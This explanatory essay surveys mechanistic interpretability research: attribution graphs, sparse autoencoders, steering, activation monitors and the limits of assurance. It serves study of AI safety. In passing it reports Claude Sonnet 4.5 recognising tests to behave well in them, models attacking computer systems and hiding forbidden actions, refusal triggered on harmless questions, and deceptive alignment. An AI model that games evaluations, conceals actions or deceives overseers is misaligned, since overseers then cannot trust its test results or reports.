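Causal abstraction requires a hypothesis to test. Researchers don't have one for most of what a large language model does, so they have looked for ways to derive hypotheses from the model's activity. Many of these methods start with sparse features, the patterns across neurons that a sparse autoencoder extracts.

A well-known example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which researchers at Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why it seems to stand for that bridge rather than for bridges or landmarks in general. It responds to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, and it is most active only when the input is about that bridge. When the Anthropic researchers amplified the feature, the model's responses mentioned the bridge in unrelated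 conversations, including when it was asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's.

These tests show that the information is present and that the model's answers can depend on it, but they don't show how the model uses the feature when it answers an ordinary question.

### One attribution graph

Anthropic's researchers addressed this in 2025 with attribution graphs, which trace how features affect one another while a model responds to a single prompt. Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues described the method in *Circuit Tracing*, and Jack Lindsey and colleagues applied it to the model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. It works like this:

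1. Train a substitute for the model's MLP blocks that does their work with sparse features, about 30 million of them in Haiku's case.
2. Run the model on a prompt, and keep a record of where each attention head attended.
3. Run the substitute with the same attention patterns, and add an error term wherever its output differs from the original's. The two now agree exactly on this prompt.
4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the answer. This is simple arithmetic because, with the attention patterns fixed, the contributions add up.
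5. Discard the weak contributions, and group features that seem to have the same meaning.
6. Test the result by changing the features in the original model.

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly continued with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The word "capital" activates another group of features that makes the model name a capital city. Together, the two groups activate features that promote the answer "Austin". A weaker path runs directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to combine two steps of reasoning with a shortcut.

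The graph implies that the model works out the state before it names the capital. If so, changing the state should change the answer. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". When they used Georgia features instead, it answered "Atlanta".

This is stronger evidence than tracing the Space Needle's location to a layer. The swap had a specific predicted result, and it changed an intermediate variable that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. For this one prompt, the graph is enough to answer all four of Hu and colleagues' questions in outline: the features carry information about Texas, the model uses it, their role is to identify the state, and they act between the city and the capital. The graph shows less about how Texas and "capital" combine to give Austin.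 It gives the strengths of the connections, which amount to a lookup table, and there may be nothing more to find.

### Gaps that show and gaps that don't

An attribution graph is a mechanism sketch with one of its gaps clearly marked. The error terms stand for whatever the sparse features failed to capture. They appear as separate nodes with no inputs, so readers can see how much of the answer depends on them. A filler term would hide how much is missing. The gap can be large. In a smaller model with 18 layers, the substitute model predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time when it ran without error terms.

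The method also leaves attention patterns unexplained, because it copies them from the original run. A graph can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, but not why the attention heads attended to "Dallas". Anthropic's researchers acknowledge this limitation, but individual graphs don't mark where it matters. It matters most when the main part of the task is choosing where to attend, as when a model answers a multiple-choice question. The indirect-object task is similar, since much of that circuit serves to direct the name movers' attention to "Mary".

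The labels can also hide gaps in the explanation. People name a feature by looking at examples that activate it, and decide which features to group together. "Texas" is a reasonable label because replacing the features it covers changes the model's answer to Sacramento. Many other labels in a graph have not been tested this way, and may describe only when a feature is active.

Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and even they capture only part of what the model does. Each graph also covers a single prompt, so showing that a mechanism is general requires more graphs or interventions on other prompts.

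### Are sparse features the model's own parts?

The evidence suggests that sparse features are not natural units of the model that any good method would find, which makes the graphs harder to interpret. Patrick Leask and others, cited by Hu and colleagues, showed in 2025 that sparse autoencoders do not arrive at a unique division of a model's activity. In one of their examples, a feature for Einstein could be broken down into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same model and data from different random starting points, and found that only about 30% of the features in a large autoencoder reappeared in another.

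Beckmann and Queloz list other problems. Some features split into several narrower ones. Others fail to respond to cases they should cover because a more specific feature responds instead, and some may reflect statistical patterns in the data more than the model's computation. Beckmann and Queloz add that researchers are already working on solutions.

However, Hu and colleagues reported in 2026 that although individual features differed between independently trained autoencoders, the larger spaces that groups of features occupied were reproducible. Similarly, in studies of modular addition, the circle recurred in many networks while accounts of the individual neurons changed.

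A graph built from another set of features might therefore represent Texas with different nodes, perhaps one for the state's cities and another for its politics. The claim that Haiku identifies the state before naming the capital could still be true, because Lindsey and colleagues tested it by replacing a group of features at once. A claim about what any one feature in that group does would be much less secure.

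## What an incomplete model is good enough for

Craver judged explanations by how many questions they let us answer about what would happen if things were different. By that standard, an incomplete model of a neural network is good enough if its user can answer her own questions with it. A user who wants to switch off a behaviour needs to know what happens when she changes one part of the network. If she wants to be sure that the behaviour will never occur, she needs to know what the network would do with every input it might receive, including inputs nobody has tried.

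People use partial models of networks mainly to predict behaviour, to steer it, to detect a bad internal state, or to assure others that something won't happen. Knowing where a function happens helps most with steering and hardly at all with assurance.

### Predicting what a model will do

Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or Arabic to a prompt written entirely in English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, using a tool that translates activations into text. They trained two copies of the model together, one to describe a set of activations and the other to rebuild the activations from that description alone.

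The researchers examined five transcripts, each with a switch into a different language. The descriptions consistently mentioned the new language well before the model produced any of it. In the Russian case, they repeatedly included the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed this to champagne.

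Knowing only that a certain layer handles the choice of language would not have been enough to make this forecast. Predicting which language was coming also required knowing what the layer's activity stood for. But all five transcripts contained a switch, so they don't show how often the same signs appear when no switch follows.

To predict which new prompts would cause a switch, the researchers needed to know more than what the activity represented. They used the descriptions to find faulty training data, which paired prompts translated into English with replies still in the original language. This pairing is part of the switch's causal history, and it suggests what kind of prompt might cause another. Tang and colleagues' predictions about the box stories were similarly broad, but they were based on the model's internal workings.

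### Steering

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions in a set correctly. When the researchers added a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They then found a single feature related to refusal and reduced its activity. Accuracy rose to 93%, a net recovery of about 58 of the 67 lost answers.

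They also worked out part of the mechanism. Features for refusal at the current position and features for harm at an earlier one combined to reduce certain heads' attention to the correct answer. Someone who only wanted correct answers would need just the feature and the direction in which to push it. The fuller account is useful for further questions. For example, it implies that weakening the harm features should also help.

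Steering can work with even less understanding. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers derived a pattern of activity for this recognition from one pair of contrasting prompts, and when they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. Nobody knew how the model recognised a test, and sparse features, which had taken years of research, did no better than this pattern.

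A location is less useful when it is slightly wrong or incomplete. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that Opus 4.6, like an earlier Claude model, plans a rhyme at the end of a couplet's first line. They edited the description of its plan from "rabbit" to "mouse", converted the edit back into activations and added it to the model. This worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. They suggest that the plan may matter most at another layer or be spread over several words, or that the conversion was imperfect. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer the model, so even choosing where to intervene can depend on how the parts are organised.

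### Detecting a bad state

A monitor doesn't have to change anything, so its designers can ignore what later layers do with the information, but they have to know what the activity represents. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use "feature" both for a pattern inside the network, which philosophers call the vehicle of a representation, and for what that pattern represents, which they call its content. Localisation finds the vehicle, but a monitor that watches the right vehicle will still raise alarms about the wrong thing if its designers have misidentified the content.

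A description of a model's internal state is hard to check when nobody can observe that state directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to detect when a model represents a situation as a test without saying so. They checked whether their tool's descriptions changed as expected between settings. The tool reported suspicion of a test more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, and less often after the researchers rewrote the evaluations to be more realistic. This is good evidence that the descriptions carry relevant information. But a tool that only responded to artificial-looking text might show the same differences, so the researchers also checked individual cases by other methods.

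They measured how much of the activity a description preserves as follows:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations / variance of the real ones)

Their tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8, which leaves 20% to 40% of the variation unexplained. A dangerous state could fall in that remainder. The descriptions are usually right about the general theme but contain false details, such as a king whom the text never mentions. Claims that recur at several neighbouring words are more reliable.

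A good detector can still be hard to use if the bad state is rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is bad, and a monitor catches 99% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million conversations it will flag 99 bad ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 1% of its alarms will be correct. Locating the bad state more precisely would help only if it reduced missed detections or false alarms.

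### Assuring that something will not happen

The 0% score for Sonnet 4.5 had looked reassuring. Even the later figure of 8% does not reliably estimate how often the model would misbehave in use, because the steering removed only part of its ability to recognise tests. Nanda, Engels and colleagues also warn that steering itself might cause some of the behaviour it seems to reveal.

Testing is a poor way to rule out rare behaviour even if the model cannot recognise a test. If a failure has probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, then:

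chance of no failures in n trials = (1 − p)ⁿ

If an event has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in each trial, the chance of never seeing it falls below 5% only after about three million trials. Those trials also have to resemble the situations in which the model will be used.

Finding a part that produces a bad behaviour does not rule out others that could, and the backup heads in GPT-2 show that a model may keep a behaviour after someone removes the main parts that produce it. Winer (2026) makes a more general argument in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. ARC, the Alignment Research Center, studies how to estimate a model's behaviour from its weights. He argues that analysing a model one neuron at a time would always miss deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing other aims, because no single neuron can be deceptive and deception depends on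 how the parts interact.

ARC hopes to detect structure as training adds it to a model, use that structure to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, and then train the model to reduce that estimate. The estimate must never assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. One working method uses a multilayer perceptron's weights to estimate its average output over random inputs, more efficiently than running the network on samples. That result holds on average over networks with random weights. Winer lists handling real-world inputs among the things ARC still needs, so nobody can yet use this approach to assure the safety of a language model.

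### What philosophers ask of an explanation

The philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook argued in 2024 that researchers trying to explain AI had relied too much on a divide-and-conquer strategy, answering separate questions about a system without showing how it works as a whole. They think safety requires an account of the whole system's functional organisation and recommend the coordinated strategies that biologists use to find mechanisms.

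Their argument is convincing for assurance, for the reason Winer gives, but less so for the other uses. Anthropic's researchers improved their safety tests of Sonnet 4.5 without an account of how the model worked as a whole. Studying the language switches also revealed a fault in the training data without such an account.

Williams and colleagues agree that the field is looking for mechanisms, but reject the idea that a network has one true decomposition. A biologist may study an organ, a cell or a molecule, and none of these is the only real level. They therefore doubt that a sparse autoencoder's splitting of one feature into several narrower ones is a defect. In their view, researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. A decomposition that works well for controlling outputs may work poorly for detecting deception. They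 also want closer study of behaviour, especially unexpected responses and patterns of failure, because different algorithms tend to fail in different ways.

This advice is sensible, but Sutter and colleagues' flexible mappings show why researchers should test any decomposition on cases they didn't use to choose it.

Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi offered a stricter definition in 2025. On their account, a mechanistic explanation of a network has to meet four conditions:

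- It explains the model itself rather than a larger system that contains it.
- It refers to things that really exist in the model.
- It gives the causal steps that lead from one state to the next.
- It makes claims that evidence could refute.

A well-tested claim about location can meet every condition in the definition except the one about causal steps. For example, the claim that "Layer 15 matters for recalling where the Space Needle is" concerns real activity in the model and could turn out to be false, but it describes no steps. The definition therefore excludes claims that only give a location, without requiring a complete account of the model.

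Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that the field can succeed only if an optimistic conjecture holds, roughly that people can understand the explanations contained in a trained network. Critics of the field doubt this conjecture.

### The dispute over complete accounts

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott set out the critics' case in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They compare networks with other complex systems such as the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can grasp perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, so an explanation a person could grasp would have to be a billion times smaller than the model. If that were possible, they argue, the model could probably have been far smaller.

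They add that any such summary would leave out the exceptions. Much of a model's complexity handles cases that no simple rule covers, and those cases are often the dangerous ones.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite problems with earlier work in the field. A 2020 study found that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly influenced a decision, barely changed when researchers set some of a network's layers to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern disappeared when researchers tried a different dataset. In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-weight model that handled one task, and those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer a top-down approach that studies patterns of activity across many neurons.

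Williams and colleagues reply that looking for mechanisms doesn't have to mean looking for the smallest parts. A weather front is a large-scale part of a mechanism, and a pattern across thousands of neurons can be one too. This removes much of the disagreement about levels. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves note that models often keep their overall behaviour after losing whole layers. They conclude that the organisation of the components matters more than the components in isolation, and Kästner and Crook could agree with that.

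The argument about size is weaker than it looks. Nobody needs one paragraph that explains everything a model does, since different questions can have different short answers. Some networks also have short explanations, such as the one that learned modular addition, but that task follows an exact rule and most of what a language model does probably doesn't. ARC's approach avoids the size limit because a computer can use an estimate based on all the weights even if no person can read it.

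The objection about exceptions is harder to answer, because an incomplete account of a mechanism can reveal only the exceptions that arise from the part it describes. These can include exceptions that nobody was looking for, as when Wang and colleagues predicted that an extra sentence about Mary would confuse GPT-2. But errors that arise from the rest of the mechanism will be a surprise. Someone who wants to steer a model can often tolerate such surprises, but someone who has promised that a behaviour will never occur cannot.

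Hendrycks and Hiscott's May 2025 judgement that the field's returns had been "roughly nonexistent" now looks too harsh. Since then, researchers have used models' internal activity to repair a safety test and to trace a fault in training data. These successes still support part of Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument, because they relied on patterns of activity rather than on tracing circuits neuron by neuron.

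### The turn to practical aims

Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, came to share some of these doubts. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he said he saw no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking. He also doubted that anyone would understand enough of a model's complications to give the robust guarantees that some people want.

That December his team at Google DeepMind announced that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering as its main aim. It called near-complete reverse-engineering "far out of reach" for several reasons. Models represent features in superposition, sometimes across layers. Sparse features leave errors that show no sign of disappearing. Self-repair makes interventions hard to interpret. Models now also work through long conversations and use outside tools, which makes their algorithms more complicated. The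 team did not rule out success with more time, and still considers the ambitious approach one reasonable bet among several.

The team now measures progress with proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for something researchers can't yet test directly. One such task is to find a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model. The team recommends trying the simplest method first. Its work on sparse autoencoders had made it wary of other measures of progress. For much of 2024 it had tried to reduce the autoencoders' errors without knowing how small an error would be good enough. It learned more from a practical test of whether detectors built on sparse features coped better with unfamiliar inputs. The team had expected that they would, but mostly they did not.

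A proxy task can also test understanding. Researchers who claim to know why a model deceives can test that claim by predicting the smallest change to the prompt that would stop the deception. This is close to Craver's standard, so the team still requires an explanation, but not a complete one.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to judging interpretability by whether a chosen measure improves. The DeepMind team acknowledges part of this danger: a lie detector could score very well on a benchmark by catching explicit admissions and still miss strategic deception. In a comment on the team's post, another critic argued that nobody can say in advance how the most important discoveries will prove useful, and that Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work this way. A reply to the comment argued that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. The history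 of biology partly supports both views. Research on the heart was useful long before anyone could describe the heart in full, but nobody could have planned the discovery of ion channels around a benefit expected within ten years.

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly tried to understand networks fully, by dividing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within six to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output may reveal less. Another is that Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to such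 behaviour.

Lindsey concedes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Translating a model's activity into text has gone better. Anthropic already uses monitors based on this, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Both laboratories have therefore moved towards steering and detection, where partial models have worked. Neither has offered a substitute for the complete account when the goal is assurance.

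### Networks with functions localised by design

Trained networks are hard to analyse part by part, so engineers might build networks that are easier to analyse this way. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, propose doing this in hardware. They argue that superposition and dense connections make it hard to assign functions to parts. The nodes in their machines would exchange less information than today's chips do, and each node would do more of the computation itself.

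They reason partly by analogy with simpler models, such as one that adds up the separate effects of its inputs:

y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

A model of house prices might have one function for floor area and another for age. Anyone can plot each function and see what it contributes. But many effects depend on combinations of inputs, which this model leaves out. With 20 inputs there are 190 possible pairs and more than a million combinations of two or more, so adding them all back would make the model hard to follow again.

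In the additive model, finding the part that handles floor area explains floor area's contribution, because the part is simple enough to plot and the design fixes how it combines with the others. The same facts can also provide assurance about the output. If there are two inputs, and f₁ never exceeds 2 and f₂ never exceeds 3, then y never exceeds β₀ + 5.

Without these restrictions, separate locations would be much less useful. Jonas and Kording's microprocessor had separate working units, and Boglioni and colleagues knew which weights held each email address, but neither fact explained how the system worked.

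Seet and colleagues' proposal could run into the same problem, because more powerful nodes would move some of the complexity from the connections into the nodes. They recognise this and suggest a penalty for complicated interactions. Their own biological example is still a reason for caution, because the brain's localisation has made it easier to control without making it easy to understand. They describe the brain as localised, and doctors can change a person's behaviour by stimulating one part of it, but Seet and colleagues admit that it would be difficult to call the brain interpretable in the sense they apply to artificial models. They attribute this to a mismatch between what neurons compute and the mathematics people use.

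The experimental evidence is also limited to small tasks. In work that Seet and colleagues cite, researchers penalised long connections while training a network, which made it more modular and interpretable but slightly reduced its performance. The positions of its neurons were only labels used to calculate the penalty. Seet and colleagues expect that companies would adopt localised hardware only if it also saved energy. The DeepMind team sees no sign that methods for building interpretable models will become cheap enough for the most advanced ones.
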